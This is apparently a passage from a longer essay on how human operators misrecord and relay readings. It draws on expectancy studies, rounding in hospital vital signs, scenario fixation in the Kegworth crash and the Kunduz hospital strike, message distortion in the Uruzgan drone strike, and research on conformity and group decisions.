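In the best-known experiment on expectancy, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave each of 12 psychology students five laboratory rats of the same strain. They told six students that their rats came from stock bred to run mazes well, and the other six that their rats would probably do badly for genetic reasons. The students then trained the rats in a maze and recorded the results. The rats said to be bred for mazes averaged about 2.3 correct runs a day, and the others about 1.5.

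This famous result is weaker evidence about misreporting than it seems, because the students' expectations may have changed the rats' performance. 1cademy's *Rosenthal and Fode's Rat Maze Experiment*, a summary for psychology students, reports that participants who expected clever rats handled them more warmly. If the well-handled rats learned faster as a result, the participants recorded a true difference. A radar operator's expectations, by contrast, don't affect whether an airliner climbs or descends.

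Rosenthal's later paper *How Often Are Our Numbers Wrong?* (1978) deals more directly with recording. He pooled 21 studies in which observers' records could be checked against what had happened. Together the studies covered more than 300 observers and about 140,000 observations. Roughly 1% of the entries were wrong, and about two-thirds of the wrong ones favoured the observer's hypothesis.

Rosenthal's figures imply about 1,400 errors, of which some 930 favoured the hypothesis and 470 went against it. If random slips are equally likely to go either way, about 470 of the favourable errors were also random. That leaves about 460, a third of all the errors, to be explained by expectation. So most of the errors were probably random, and expectation altered something like one entry in 300.

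That rate is low, but it comes mostly from calm research settings, so it isn't a reliable guide to what happens on a ship under fire. It also averages over very different tasks. One wrong entry among thousands hardly changes an experiment's average, but when someone acts on a single reading, an error in it can't be averaged out.

Psychologists have also disputed how reliably expectancy effects appear. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, repeated another of Rosenthal and Fode's experiments, in which experimenters collect people's ratings of photographs after hearing what ratings to expect. Chow gave experimenters different information about the likely results and found no sign that it influenced the ratings they obtained. The tasks differ, so this does not refute the count of recording errors, but it suggests that giving someone an expectation is not always enough to change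 the data they collect.

### Favourite numbers

Hospitals and clinics provide far more data than any laboratory, because staff copy millions of readings into records. Few studies have compared the copies with the devices' logs. Researchers instead look for numbers that turn up too often. A blood pressure measured to the nearest unit should end in 0 about one time in ten, so a large excess of zeros suggests that someone has been rounding.

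*Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* (Kottke, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studied 11 American clinics before and after they replaced manual measurement with automated devices. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* (von Dadelszen, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 911,500 values from women, most of them pregnant, in six African and South Asian countries. Staff read the women's blood pressure from a digital display and typed it into an app. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (Jackson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) used almost 4.4 million sets of observations from four hospitals in Oxfordshire. Nurses and healthcare assistants there copied readings from a machine into a tablet computer fixed to the same stand, with no automatic check that the two agreed.

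| Study | Measurement | Readings ending in 0 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kottke and colleagues | Blood pressure, read manually to an even number | 32.8% | 20% |
| Kottke and colleagues | Blood pressure, automated device | 12.4% | 10% |
| von Dadelszen and colleagues | Blood pressure, typed in from a digital read-out | 14.2% | 10% |
| Jackson and colleagues | Heart rate, copied from a machine to a tablet | 12.1% | 10% |

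Automated devices removed most of the excess final zeros, but two to four remained in every hundred readings. Jackson and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the Oxfordshire data and estimated that staff had rounded 2.2% of systolic pressures (the upper blood pressure figure) and 2.4% of heart rates to the nearest ten, even though the exact number was on a screen beside the tablet.

These figures are the closest available to an error rate for copying by hand, and they are probably too low, because typing 182 for 128 or copying the previous patient's pressure doesn't produce a surplus of zeros. Device faults can also make the rate look too high. Von Dadelszen and colleagues found that 6.6% of diastolic pressures, the lower figure, were exactly 62. They attributed this to the device's algorithm, which means the staff had correctly copied a faulty output.

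Rounding to the nearest ten usually has little effect on the average, because it moves about as many readings up as down. It also has little to do with what the person expects of a particular patient. Other favourite numbers do bias readings in one direction. Kottke and colleagues found a surplus of systolic readings of exactly 138, just under the 140 at which doctors commonly diagnose high blood pressure.

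In some of the programmes that von Dadelszen and colleagues studied, health workers had to refer a woman for care if her reading reached 140. The researchers looked for a sudden break in the number of readings at that point. In Pakistan and Mozambique, staff recorded 140 less often than the surrounding figures would predict. In India, they seemed to record it more often, although the evidence did not meet the researchers' standard of significance. There was no clear sign of either pattern in Kenya or Nigeria.

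Expectation probably doesn't explain all of this. A health worker who types 138 for 140 may believe that the woman is well, but may also want to spare her a long journey to hospital. Von Dadelszen and colleagues suggest that Nigeria didn't have the problem because staff there used a newer device with a traffic light that everyone in the room could see. But staff in a second Mozambican group also used the newer device and still avoided recording 140, although no referral rule applied to them.

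*Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China* reports a larger discrepancy, with systolic pressure averaging 130.2 under the conventional procedure and 142.5 under an automated one. Rounding to the nearest ten shifts a reading by at most five, so it cannot explain a gap of 12. Either conditions differed between the two procedures, or staff using the conventional one recorded values that were too low.

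The clearest bias in the Oxfordshire records was in body temperature. Exactly 36.0 °C made up 15% of all temperatures, whereas the overall distribution implied about 4%. Jackson and colleagues estimated that staff had entered 36.0 instead of the true value in 11.3% of cases, about five times the rate of rounding for blood pressure.

Staff were much more likely to record a temperature of 36.0 when they had reason to think the patient was fine. After a normal temperature, 16.0% of the next readings were 36.0, compared with 5.7% after an abnormal one. Some of that difference is real, because a fever takes time to pass, but the researchers judged that this was not enough to explain all of it. Blood pressure showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Heart rate showed the opposite pattern, with more rounding after an abnormal reading, perhaps because people are more inclined to round three-digit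 numbers.

The thermometer was separate from the rest of the equipment, and Jackson and colleagues suspect that in many cases nobody used it. If so, the entry reflected only the nurse's impression that the patient looked well. The early warning score that British hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients gives a point for 36.0 and none for 36.1, so the habit of writing 36.0 could make a healthy patient look slightly worse. That suggests nurses did it out of routine and not to keep patients' scores down.

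Respiratory rates show particularly well how a general impression can end up in a record as a measurement, although a wrong rate is not strictly a relay error. Nurses usually count breaths by watching the chest, so there is no display to misread. In *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, Badawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) studied records from six American hospitals and concluded that entries of 18 and 20 often stood for "normal". The recorded rates varied no more on the day before a patient went into intensive care than they had on admission, even in patients whose breathing was failing.

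Gonem, Stones and colleagues (2025) compared nurses' readings with a sensor's in *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards*. They fitted 31 patients in Nottingham with an adhesive patch that measured breathing continuously, and matched 1,121 of its readings with rates that nurses had recorded within 15 minutes. The nurses wrote 20 breaths per minute in 22.7% of cases and 21 in only 3.4%. The sensor's readings formed a smooth curve, without a sharp drop between 20 and 21.

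A rate of 21 adds two points to the early warning score and may oblige the nurse to call for help, so the sharp drop in recorded rates at 21 might reflect nurses' wish to avoid that. It might also have an innocent explanation, since a nurse who counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can record 20 or 24 but never 21. Comparison with the sensor can't show which explanation is right, because the sensor read 2.5 breaths higher than the nurses on average and individual pairs of readings differed widely. Gonem and colleagues thought it needed further development before widespread use in hospitals.

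Counting breaths seems to help. In *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, a study of family doctors, those who counted identified 86% of the patients breathing 22 times a minute or more, while those who estimated identified only 43%. The samples were small and the margins of error overlap. The doctors who estimated missed more than half of the fast breathers but wrongly classed only 4% of the other patients as fast, so their errors were mostly towards "normal".

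*Improving Respiratory Rate Accuracy* (2019) describes an American hospital unit that retrained its staff and gave them timers. The share of recorded rates within two breaths of a careful reference count rose from 36% to 58%, and the typical recorded rate fell from 18 to 14 breaths a minute. The number staff habitually recorded in this unit had been too high, whereas nurses' figures appeared too low when compared with the Nottingham sensor's. Recorded rates drift towards the habitual number, so the direction of the error depends on the patient's true rate.

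Some evidence suggests that nurses' impressions are useful. Gonem and colleagues cite one study in which manual respiratory rates predicted admission to intensive care better than automated ones. The researchers suggested that nurses had adjusted the numbers up or down according to how worried they were about the patient. But in another study, automated rates predicted death in hospital and manual ones did not. Even if the first study is right, adjusting the rate is a poor way to record worry, because a doctor who sees an entry of 24 cannot tell whether the nurse counted 24 breaths or counted 20 and raised the number out of concern.

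## How a settled story survives contrary readings

Repeated readings usually protect against a single bad one. If a nurse writes down a habitual number instead of counting breaths, the next nurse who counts them can correct the record. This protection fails when the person at the display has settled on an explanation and fits each new reading to it. This is scenario fixation, which the inquiry into Flight 655 called "scenario fulfillment".

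In theory, a few contrary readings should overturn a settled story. In the earlier radar example, one contrary glance lowered the operator's confidence in a descent from 95% to 68%. A second would lower it to 19%, and a third to less than 3%. These figures assume that the glances are independent, since looking three times at a faulty instrument is little better than looking once. They also assume that the operator gives each glance its full weight.

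### How the story takes hold

The story begins with an early identification, which people often make on thin evidence because they need something to act on. A label such as "F-14" or "the right engine" also suggests a cause and leads people to expect certain things to happen next. They may then check whether each new reading fits those expectations and forget to ask whether it would fit another explanation equally well.

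The story also influences which readings people look for. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* cites a pooled analysis of 91 studies, which found that people who had already made a choice sought 1.92 pieces of supporting information for every opposing piece, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations.

People also reinterpret new information, even before they make a decision. *The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) found that people judged new information too favourably to whichever option was ahead, even if they had begun with no preference. This distortion was larger than the distortion after a decision, when people want to justify their choice. A 1998 follow-up by the same researchers, *Predecisional distortion of product information*, found that distortion before a decision was roughly twice as large as distortion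 after one, and that it appeared even when people didn't have to choose.

In such experiments, people typically compare two options and receive the facts one at a time. As DeKay (2015) explains in *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice*, they rate each fact and update their preference before seeing the next. Researchers then compare the ratings with those of people who had no favourite.

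The size of the distortion varies. Carlson and Pearo measured an average of 0.43 points on a nine-point scale among graduate students and university staff choosing between two real wines. Russo, Meloy and Wilks measured 1.37 points among professional salespeople choosing between two hypothetical restaurants. A nine-point scale has four points on either side of neutral, so a 1.37-point distortion would move the rating of a neutral fact about a third of the way to full support for the leading option.

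Even a small distortion matters because it compounds. Suppose a first clue makes one explanation twice as likely as another, and the next five readings favour neither. Someone who weighs the readings correctly stays at 2 to 1, while someone who takes each as favouring the first explanation by 1.5 to 1 reaches about 15 to 1, or 94% confidence. If a clear contrary reading then favours the other explanation by 9 to 1, the first person's confidence falls to 18% and they should change their mind. The second person's confidence falls only to 63%, so they keep their original view.

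Warnings don't reliably prevent this. Newswise describes two experiments in which Carlson and Russo showed mock jurors a court video telling them not to reach hasty conclusions. In the first experiment, 75% of the students still distorted some evidence to fit the verdict they were leaning towards.

In *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, a study of risky choices, practice over four similar problems reduced distortion a little but did not eliminate it. Distortion increased when earlier information remained available, apparently because reviewing it strengthened people's emerging preferences. This suggests that keeping old readings on a screen won't necessarily help someone reconsider.

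All these experiments concern people's opinions of information that was often ambiguous. No participant had to read a gauge and report the number. The experiments help explain how people can see an unclear sign as support for what they already think, but they are weaker evidence that someone will misreport a clear one.

Time pressure makes fixation more likely because people have to choose their first explanation from fewer readings. A heavy workload then leaves nobody free to check it. Both happened in the cockpit of a British airliner in 1989.

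### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing on its way from London to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The pilots shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The damaged engine lost power as they approached East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

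The official account is Trimble's (1990) *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*. Trimble's team had recordings of the engine data and the pilots' voices, so they could compare what the pilots said with what the instruments showed.

| Time after first vibration | Left engine | Right engine | What the pilots said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 seconds | Fan speed swinging between 99% and 74%; vibration at the top of its scale | Steady and normal | First officer: "It's the le... it's the right one." Commander: "Okay, throttle it back." |
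| From 43 seconds | Fan speed steady at about 96%; fuel flow erratic; vibration still at the top | Idling | Commander: "Shut it down", then "Seems to be running alright now" |
| 2 min 7 s | Vibration still at the top | Running until now | First officer shuts down the right engine |
| 7 min 23 s | Idling; vibration reduced | Off | Commander: "Now what indications did we actually get" |
| 14 min 58 s | Power increased; vibration back at the top | Off | Neither pilot comments on the vibration |
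| 18 min 44 s | Sudden loss of power | Off | Commander tells first officer to restart the right engine |

There is strong evidence of what the instruments displayed. The recorder took its fan speeds and temperatures from the pilots' instrument system, and tests showed no condition in which the recorded and displayed values could differ. The vibration readings are slightly less certain because the recorder sampled them only every 64 seconds, but later tests showed that damage this severe would have driven the gauge to the top of its scale within two seconds.

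The commander had just taken over the controls and asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer's answer contradicted the display, and he later had no memory of what he had seen. Trimble suggested that he might have found the instruments hard to interpret, or might have looked only during a six-second lull in the left engine's fluctuations. Neither suggestion explains why he chose the right-hand engine. His answer was probably more than a slip of the tongue, because the commander said "throttle it back" without naming an engine and the first officer closed the right-hand throttle.

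Scenario fixation doesn't explain this first mistake either, since the pilots had known about the problem for only a few seconds. The commander later said he had suspected the right engine because he thought that the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin and that this engine supplied most of the cabin's air. According to *Boeing 737-400*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, this reasoning would have suited earlier aircraft he had flown. But Trimble doubted that it had much influence in so short a time, and thought it more likely that the commander had provisionally accepted his colleague's answer. Like the phantom cues in the flight-simulator study, the reason may have become important only afterwards.

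Just before closing the right throttle, the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, which had been adjusting engine power automatically. This most probably allowed the left engine to recover from its surges, so the shuddering stopped within a second or two of the right throttle closing, and the mistake looked correct. The commander later recalled that the smell and smoke cleared once the right engine was off, which finally convinced him.

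Contrary evidence was still available. The left vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for about three minutes, but neither pilot appears to have noticed it. Many passengers continued to feel the vibration. The commander remembered none after the right throttle closed, and it may have seemed slight to him after the violent surges.

To learn more, the commander asked the flight service manager whether there had been smoke in the cabin, and the manager confirmed that there had. The answer could not test the story, because smoke could have come from either engine. Asking what anyone had seen outside would probably have been far more useful, since three cabin attendants at the back had seen signs of fire from the left engine.

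The commander then told the passengers that the trouble was with the right engine. Many who had seen fire on the left were puzzled, but nobody raised it with the cabin crew. The three attendants said afterwards that they had not heard him mention the right engine.

The captain's best chance to reconsider came about seven minutes after the first vibration, when he began to go over the symptoms. Air traffic control interrupted with a new heading, a lower altitude and a change of radio frequency, and he never resumed the review. The first officer spent two minutes trying to reprogram the flight computer for the diversion. By then the left engine was idling and its vibration reading had fallen, so another look at the gauges might not have exposed the mistake.

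Trimble said stress could have contributed in two ways. People under stress want to know what is wrong, so they may identify the problem too quickly. They may also be reluctant to question an answer that has relieved their uncertainty. But he found no sign that stress had affected these pilots unusually badly, and thought only an exceptional crew would have doubted that closing the throttle had stopped the shuddering.

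### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), known in the United States as Doctors Without Borders. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The crew had meant to attack a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away, and one crew member questioned the story that the hospital was that building.

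CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, published a summary of its investigation. As quoted by Red River Radio (2016), the summary says the Special Forces commander on the ground sent targeting information to the crew through an air controller. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the aircraft's system directed them to an open field. The aircraft was some distance from the city, which probably made the system less accurate.

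The crew therefore looked for the target by eye, using a description that Afghan forces had relayed through the controller. They settled on the hospital, which, according to CENTCOM, "generally matched" the physical description.

Later the targeting system pointed to the intended building. The television sensor operator warned that they might have the wrong target and suggested that another structure was the right one. The crew consulted the ground commander and the controller, then turned the weapons back to the hospital.

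This was closer to an override than to a relay error, because the sensor operator reported the display accurately and the others heard the warning before the crew returned to the first building. So even an accurate report may not change a settled story. The effect of colleagues repeating the same identification is a separate problem.

The description was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. If it fitted both buildings equally well, it gave no reason to prefer the hospital, however close the match. The coordinates did distinguish between the buildings, provided the system was working properly.

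Another check, comparing the coordinates of the building in the gunship's sights with the military's "No Strike List", would have identified it as a hospital. MSF had given American officials the hospital's correct coordinates, and the military had entered them properly on the list.

### Klein's objection

The psychologist Gary Klein studies decisions in the field, where people are short of time and information. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, Klein (2015) describes intuition as knowledge built from large numbers of patterns learned through experience. He contrasts this view with research that treats intuition as a source of bias.

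On this view, an experienced operator recognises a familiar type of situation, which suggests what to expect and what to do. Keeping to that assessment when one reading disagrees is often sensible, because instruments do fail and an operator who started again after every odd reading would get little done. Accidents, on this view, come mainly from missing or misleading information and from displays that hide what matters. *Decision Making in Action* (1993), which Klein co-edited, includes a chapter by Marvin Cohen that questions how researchers identify biases. Investigators face a similar difficulty, because they already know which reading was right.

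Most of what happened at Kegworth after the first 19 seconds supports Klein. The pilots acted and the shuddering stopped, which gave them good reason to think they had found the fault. The display also made the contrary evidence hard to see. Trimble found that when the vibration gauge was at maximum, its small illuminated marker sat close to a more prominent number in the same colour.

The commander rarely looked at the vibration gauges because he thought them unreliable. He had some reason to, since older gauges often picked up vibration from sources other than the engines, and some British airlines had permission to fly with them disconnected. The gauges on this aircraft were much better, but his training had not pointed this out. Trimble thought that a visual warning showing which engine was vibrating would probably have prevented the accident's first error.

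Klein's view is harder to apply to the first 19 seconds. The main instruments showed one engine fluctuating and the other steady, and both pilots had been trained to study the indications before acting. Trimble blamed the wrong diagnosis on their haste, not on a failure of the display.

Pilots' opinions of the new instruments give Klein some support even here. Trimble's investigators surveyed pilots a few months after the crash, and 64% of those at British Midland and 39% of those at other airlines thought the display did not draw attention effectively to rapid changes. The crash may have influenced those answers, particularly at British Midland. The display's weakness at attracting attention also matters less here because the crew already knew something was wrong and only had to compare two engines.

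Klein himself agreed with Kahneman, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn from it. The pilots at Kegworth had not had that chance. The commander had flown this version of the 737 for 23 hours and the first officer for 53. The airline had no simulator with the new display, and neither pilot had trained for heavy vibration combined with smoke. They may have been matching patterns as Klein describes, but using ones that did not fit this emergency.

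Kunduz is harder for Klein to explain. Poor information explains the original identification well, because the system had pointed to a field and the crew had only a description to work from. The crew also had reason to be wary of the system after that. But the system later pointed to a building, and a crew member said aloud that it might be the right one. The crew now had the correct information and still returned to the hospital. Their distrust may have been justified at first and then lasted too long, as scenario fixation would predict.

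The case favours fixation but does not prove it, because CENTCOM named poor communication, coordination and situational awareness among the human errors, and these could explain the crew's choice even if no one distorted the evidence. For example, if the ground commander and the controller did not understand that the crew was choosing between two buildings, their replies could have sounded like confirmation of the hospital.

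### Evidence that could separate the two views

Researchers could test these explanations by giving two groups of experienced operators the same readings about an unchanging situation in different orders. If the display is the whole problem, both groups should reach similar conclusions. If an early story distorts how operators interpret later readings, those who saw the misleading reading first should be more likely to stick with the wrong conclusion.

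Investigators could also bring in new operators just as the contrary reading appears, giving them the same screen, workload and time limit but not the story. If the newcomers miss the reading as often as the original crew, the display is probably at fault. If they notice it and the original crew doesn't, the story is the more likely cause. For Kegworth, this would mean starting fresh pilots in a simulator at the point after the right throttle had closed, with the left vibration gauge at its maximum.

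Accident records seldom allow such a clean comparison. *Decision Errors and Accidents* (Strauch, 2016) applies Klein's approach to accident investigations, including one in which investigators had to assess a ship captain's thinking without recorded data. Even the good recordings from Kegworth don't show where either pilot was looking, so investigators can't tell from them whether a pilot never looked at the vibration gauge or saw it and dismissed it.

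## How teams repeat and strengthen a wrong report

By the time the commander at Kegworth told the passengers that the right engine was at fault, dozens of people had heard the diagnosis, but perhaps only the first officer had looked at the instruments to reach it.

When team members retell a report, they may drop or change some of its content. People who hear it from several colleagues may treat the repetition as confirmation, even when all the colleagues got it from the same source. This second mistake is called false corroboration. It drives group reinforcement, in which the team grows more confident in a report that nobody has checked independently.

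### What retelling loses

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied retelling in 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and discussed it with the second person. The second then talked to the third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 items of information in the conversations and tracked each one down the chains.

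In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 items. The next person repeated 13 of them, and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way also added seven new items, two of which survived. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about 20% of the items per step. At that rate, an item has roughly an even chance of surviving three retellings and a one-in-three chance of surviving five.

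The conversations became more alarming as they lost detail, because positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones. Speakers tended to keep the statements that suited their own view of the risk, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' opinions moved towards what they heard (0.55). People near the end of a chain therefore picked up an attitude to triclosan but heard little of the evidence for it.

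These were relaxed conversations about long articles, and nobody had a duty to be exact. People have much less to forget when they report an altitude or a vehicle count. But losing one word can completely change the meaning of a short message, as happened in Afghanistan in 2010.

### Three reports or one

Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A colleague reads a display and reports that the claim is true. If such a report favours the claim 4 to 1, the odds become:

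1/4 × 4/1 = 1, or even odds (50%)

If two more colleagues read the evidence separately and agree, each multiplies the odds by four again:

1/4 × 4/1 × 4/1 × 4/1 = 16, or 16 to 1 (94%)

If the two colleagues only repeat what the first one said, they add no evidence and the odds stay even. The listener hears three people agree in both cases. A listener who mistakes the copies for separate readings will feel 94% sure of claims that are false half the time.

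Most teams fall somewhere in between. Suppose each later colleague repeats the first report half the time and otherwise checks the evidence, reading it correctly 80% of the time. Each will then agree with the first report 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5, and all three reports together bring the odds to 2.25 to 1, a 69% probability.

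A colleague who contradicts the first report can't have copied it, so the contradiction still counts 4 to 1 against the claim. In a team whose members often echo each other, one dissenter therefore tells the listener much more than one extra supporter.

Separate readers are no protection if they all read the same broken gauge.

The same arithmetic applies to the three Vincennes watchstanders who supported the tactical information coordinator's report of a descent. Admiral Crowe doubted that their reports were independent. With the figures used above, four independent reports would turn odds of 1 to 4 into 64 to 1, but one report repeated by three others would only make the odds even. The real values are unknown, but if Crowe was right, most of the support that the three men seemed to provide could disappear.

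The men had many chances to repeat one another's reports on the crowded circuit. They could also have agreed without copying anyone, if the falling wreckage left several of them with the same false memory.

The air tracker's memory is harder to explain as a repetition of the coordinator's reports, because he placed the descent well before those reports began. But his memory is also weak support for them, because he described a descent at a different time and place.

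### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, American Special Forces and Afghan troops were preparing to search the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, for a bomb factory. Three vehicles carrying civilians were driving through the hills several kilometres away, and at 08:46 American helicopters attacked them. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the strike killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12. Other counts of the dead are 15 or 16.

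The record of who told whom what is unusually good. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the military's transcript of the radio traffic and cockpit conversation in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, interviewed the participants and had a sergeant read the video analysts' typed messages into the record. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, puts the messages and testimony in order.

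The pictures came from a Predator drone. Its pilot, sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator worked at an Air Force base in Nevada. Video analysts in Florida watched the same pictures and typed what they saw into a chat room. The coordinator read their messages aloud to the crew, and the pilot radioed a ground controller in Khod. The controller, an Air Force sergeant, passed information to the ground force commander, who had the authority to order a strike.

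The table follows the reports about who was in the vehicles. "MAM" is military shorthand for a military-aged male.

| Local time | From | To | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:36 | Analysts | Predator crew | "At least one child" near an SUV |
| 05:38 | Analysts | Predator crew | "Two children" at the SUV |
| 05:38 | Predator pilot | Ground controller | "Two possible children" in the SUV |
| 05:40 | Analysts | Predator crew | A man "assisted child" into the SUV |
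| 05:41 | Predator pilot | Ground controller | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 06:20 | Analysts, through the coordinator | Predator crew | "Adolescent" near the SUV |
| 07:35 | Predator pilot | Ground controller | Mostly military-aged males, "approximately two children" |
| 07:38 | Predator pilot | Ground controller | 21 MAMs, no females, "two possible children" |
| 07:38 | Predator pilot, asked about ages | Ground controller | "Early teens" |
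| 07:40 | Predator pilot, citing the analysts | Ground controller | "Only one adolescent" |
| 09:00, after the strike | Predator pilot | Helicopter commander | Looking for weapons on "the remaining MAMs" |

The first change came at 05:38, when the pilot relayed the analysts' report of "children" as "possible children". He later told McHale that the crew did this whenever they were unsure of an analyst's identification. Passing on the crew's doubt was reasonable, but his wording made it sound like the analysts' doubt. If he had said that the analysts saw two children and the crew had not, the controller would have known both views.

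It is not certain that the analysts left out the word "possible". The sergeant who read their messages aloud may not have read them verbatim, and he maintained that everything had been "possible" before the strike. But none of the messages about children that he read out contained the word.

At 05:34 the analysts reported a "possible weapon" on a man in the pick-up, and the pilot passed this on as a possible rifle. He and the sensor operator thought they had seen a rifle themselves. Within four minutes, the pilot had made the report of a weapon more specific and the report of children less certain. Both changes fit what the crew already believed.

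The report of human shields came from something the crew saw themselves. They thought two men were wrestling in the back of the pick-up, and the pilot radioed his interpretation without consulting the analysts, who had just reported a man helping a child into a different vehicle. It is impossible to tell whether the crew had reinterpreted that event or were watching another one.

The change from "child" to "adolescent" is harder to blame on the crew alone. The sensor operator suggested "maybe a teenager" soon after the first report of a child, and the crew wanted the analysts to review that identification. But the analysts themselves reported an adolescent at 06:20. They may have had a better view by then, or the crew's scepticism may have influenced them.

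The sensor operator had also looked again. According to transcript extracts published by the anti-war campaigner Swanson, he said at 07:37 that he had seen someone short enough to be a child. When the controller asked a minute later whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, the sensor operator guessed about 12, and the pilot reported "early teens". Neither consulted the analysts first, although the analysts then confirmed the description.

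Changing "child" to "adolescent" moved the passenger into a group that the controller regarded as potential fighters. He told McHale that he thought of an adolescent as a young adult of about 15 and that a military-aged male could be as young as 13. On the radio he replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". The pilot also used "double digit age range", which starts at ten.

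A military lawyer at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar drew the opposite conclusion from the reports of children. He thought the video was so poor that anyone the analysts could identify as a child must be quite young. He advised that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike.

The analysts were interpreting the same poor video, so their messages were not a reliable record of who was in the vehicles. The pilot accurately relayed their incorrect count of "no females". Seven minutes before the pilot referred to "the remaining MAMs", a safety observer had asked whether some of the survivors were wearing burqas. The pilot answered that everyone had been identified as male.

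The ground force commander had asked his headquarters for an "AirTIC", an unofficial term for calling aircraft in case fighting started. "TIC" stands for "troops in contact", meaning soldiers are already exchanging fire. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, the word "Air" had dropped out, and the duty officer there logged an ordinary TIC.

The crews rushed to take off because they believed that soldiers they knew were in a battle. Shortly after 06:30 their commander, a lieutenant, radioed that they were responding to a TIC (troops in contact) with two or three armed trucks and 35 to 50 Taliban. The lieutenant did not mention children, whom the analysts had first reported an hour earlier.

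At 07:08 the controller suggested that the vehicles, which had turned west, might be trying to flank his position. Two minutes later an analyst wrote to the Predator crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking". The coordinator replied that passing jets had frightened the drivers. Nobody gave the analyst's assessment to the controller.

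The pilot told McHale he had thought that assuming the vehicles might still be flanking was safer for the soldiers on the ground. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the troops when the Americans first saw them and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters fired.

According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, the controller spoke of "tactical maneuvering" at 05:03, when he knew from the pictures only that the vehicles were heading roughly towards Khod. Six minutes later the Predator pilot found one of the vehicles and reported "definite tactical movement". The controller was now hearing much the same description from someone with a camera, although the pilot may have got the idea from him.

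A new detail also appeared when the controller repeated the pilot's report. At 05:13 the pilot said that people near the vehicles were carrying objects the crew could not identify. A minute later the controller said the pilot was showing people with "cylindrical objects". Swanson's extracts contain no earlier mention of the objects' shape. The controller had been worried about mortars, which have a cylindrical tube.

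A gunship had also been watching the vehicles, but it ran short of fuel and left at 05:34. The analysts' supervisor doubled the number of people at every position, and staff at two headquarters followed the events on large screens. They were all watching video from one drone, so the extra viewers could offer other interpretations of it but no independent view of the vehicles.

The Americans had also intercepted radio messages in which insurgents discussed gathering for an attack, but the messages did not identify the three vehicles. The controller said only that he suspected one of the groups talking was in the vehicles. The intercepts and the video seemed to confirm each other because the listeners had already connected the two.

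The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes McHale's conclusion that the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that they "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), he found that the crew led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The transcript shows that the pilot did tell the controller about possible children at least three times, but in words that made them easier to disregard.

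More accurate wording might not have prevented the strike, given the controller's view of armed 12-year-olds. The missing assessment of the vehicles' movement may have mattered more. The commander believed the vehicles were completing an encirclement of his troops, which the analyst's message directly contradicted.

### Pressure to agree and facts nobody shares

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Solomon Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which people misreported something they could see clearly. Participants had to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People who answered alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Asch then placed 123 students in groups whose other members were secretly working with him and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When this happened, the students went along with the group 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of the students never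 did.

One person giving a wrong answer hardly affected the participants, but two produced an error rate of 13.6%, and three raised it to 31.8%. The participants could not know that the others were following a script, so to them it seemed that several people had independently disagreed. It was reasonable to give that disagreement some weight, though perhaps not enough to override their own judgment on such an easy comparison.

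Asch's interviews suggested that few participants had actually seen the lines differently. Many decided that their own judgement must be wrong, and others did not want to stand out. Someone investigating a false report may therefore hear the same words from a relay who misread the screen and from one who read it correctly but gave in to colleagues. Someone who knowingly gives a false reading to fit in is, strictly speaking, lying.

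A team can also fail without any pressure to conform, because its members never mention the facts that only they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The full set of facts favoured one candidate. When every student had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. When each student saw only some of the candidate's strengths, 18% of the groups chose that candidate, although each group collectively still had all the facts.

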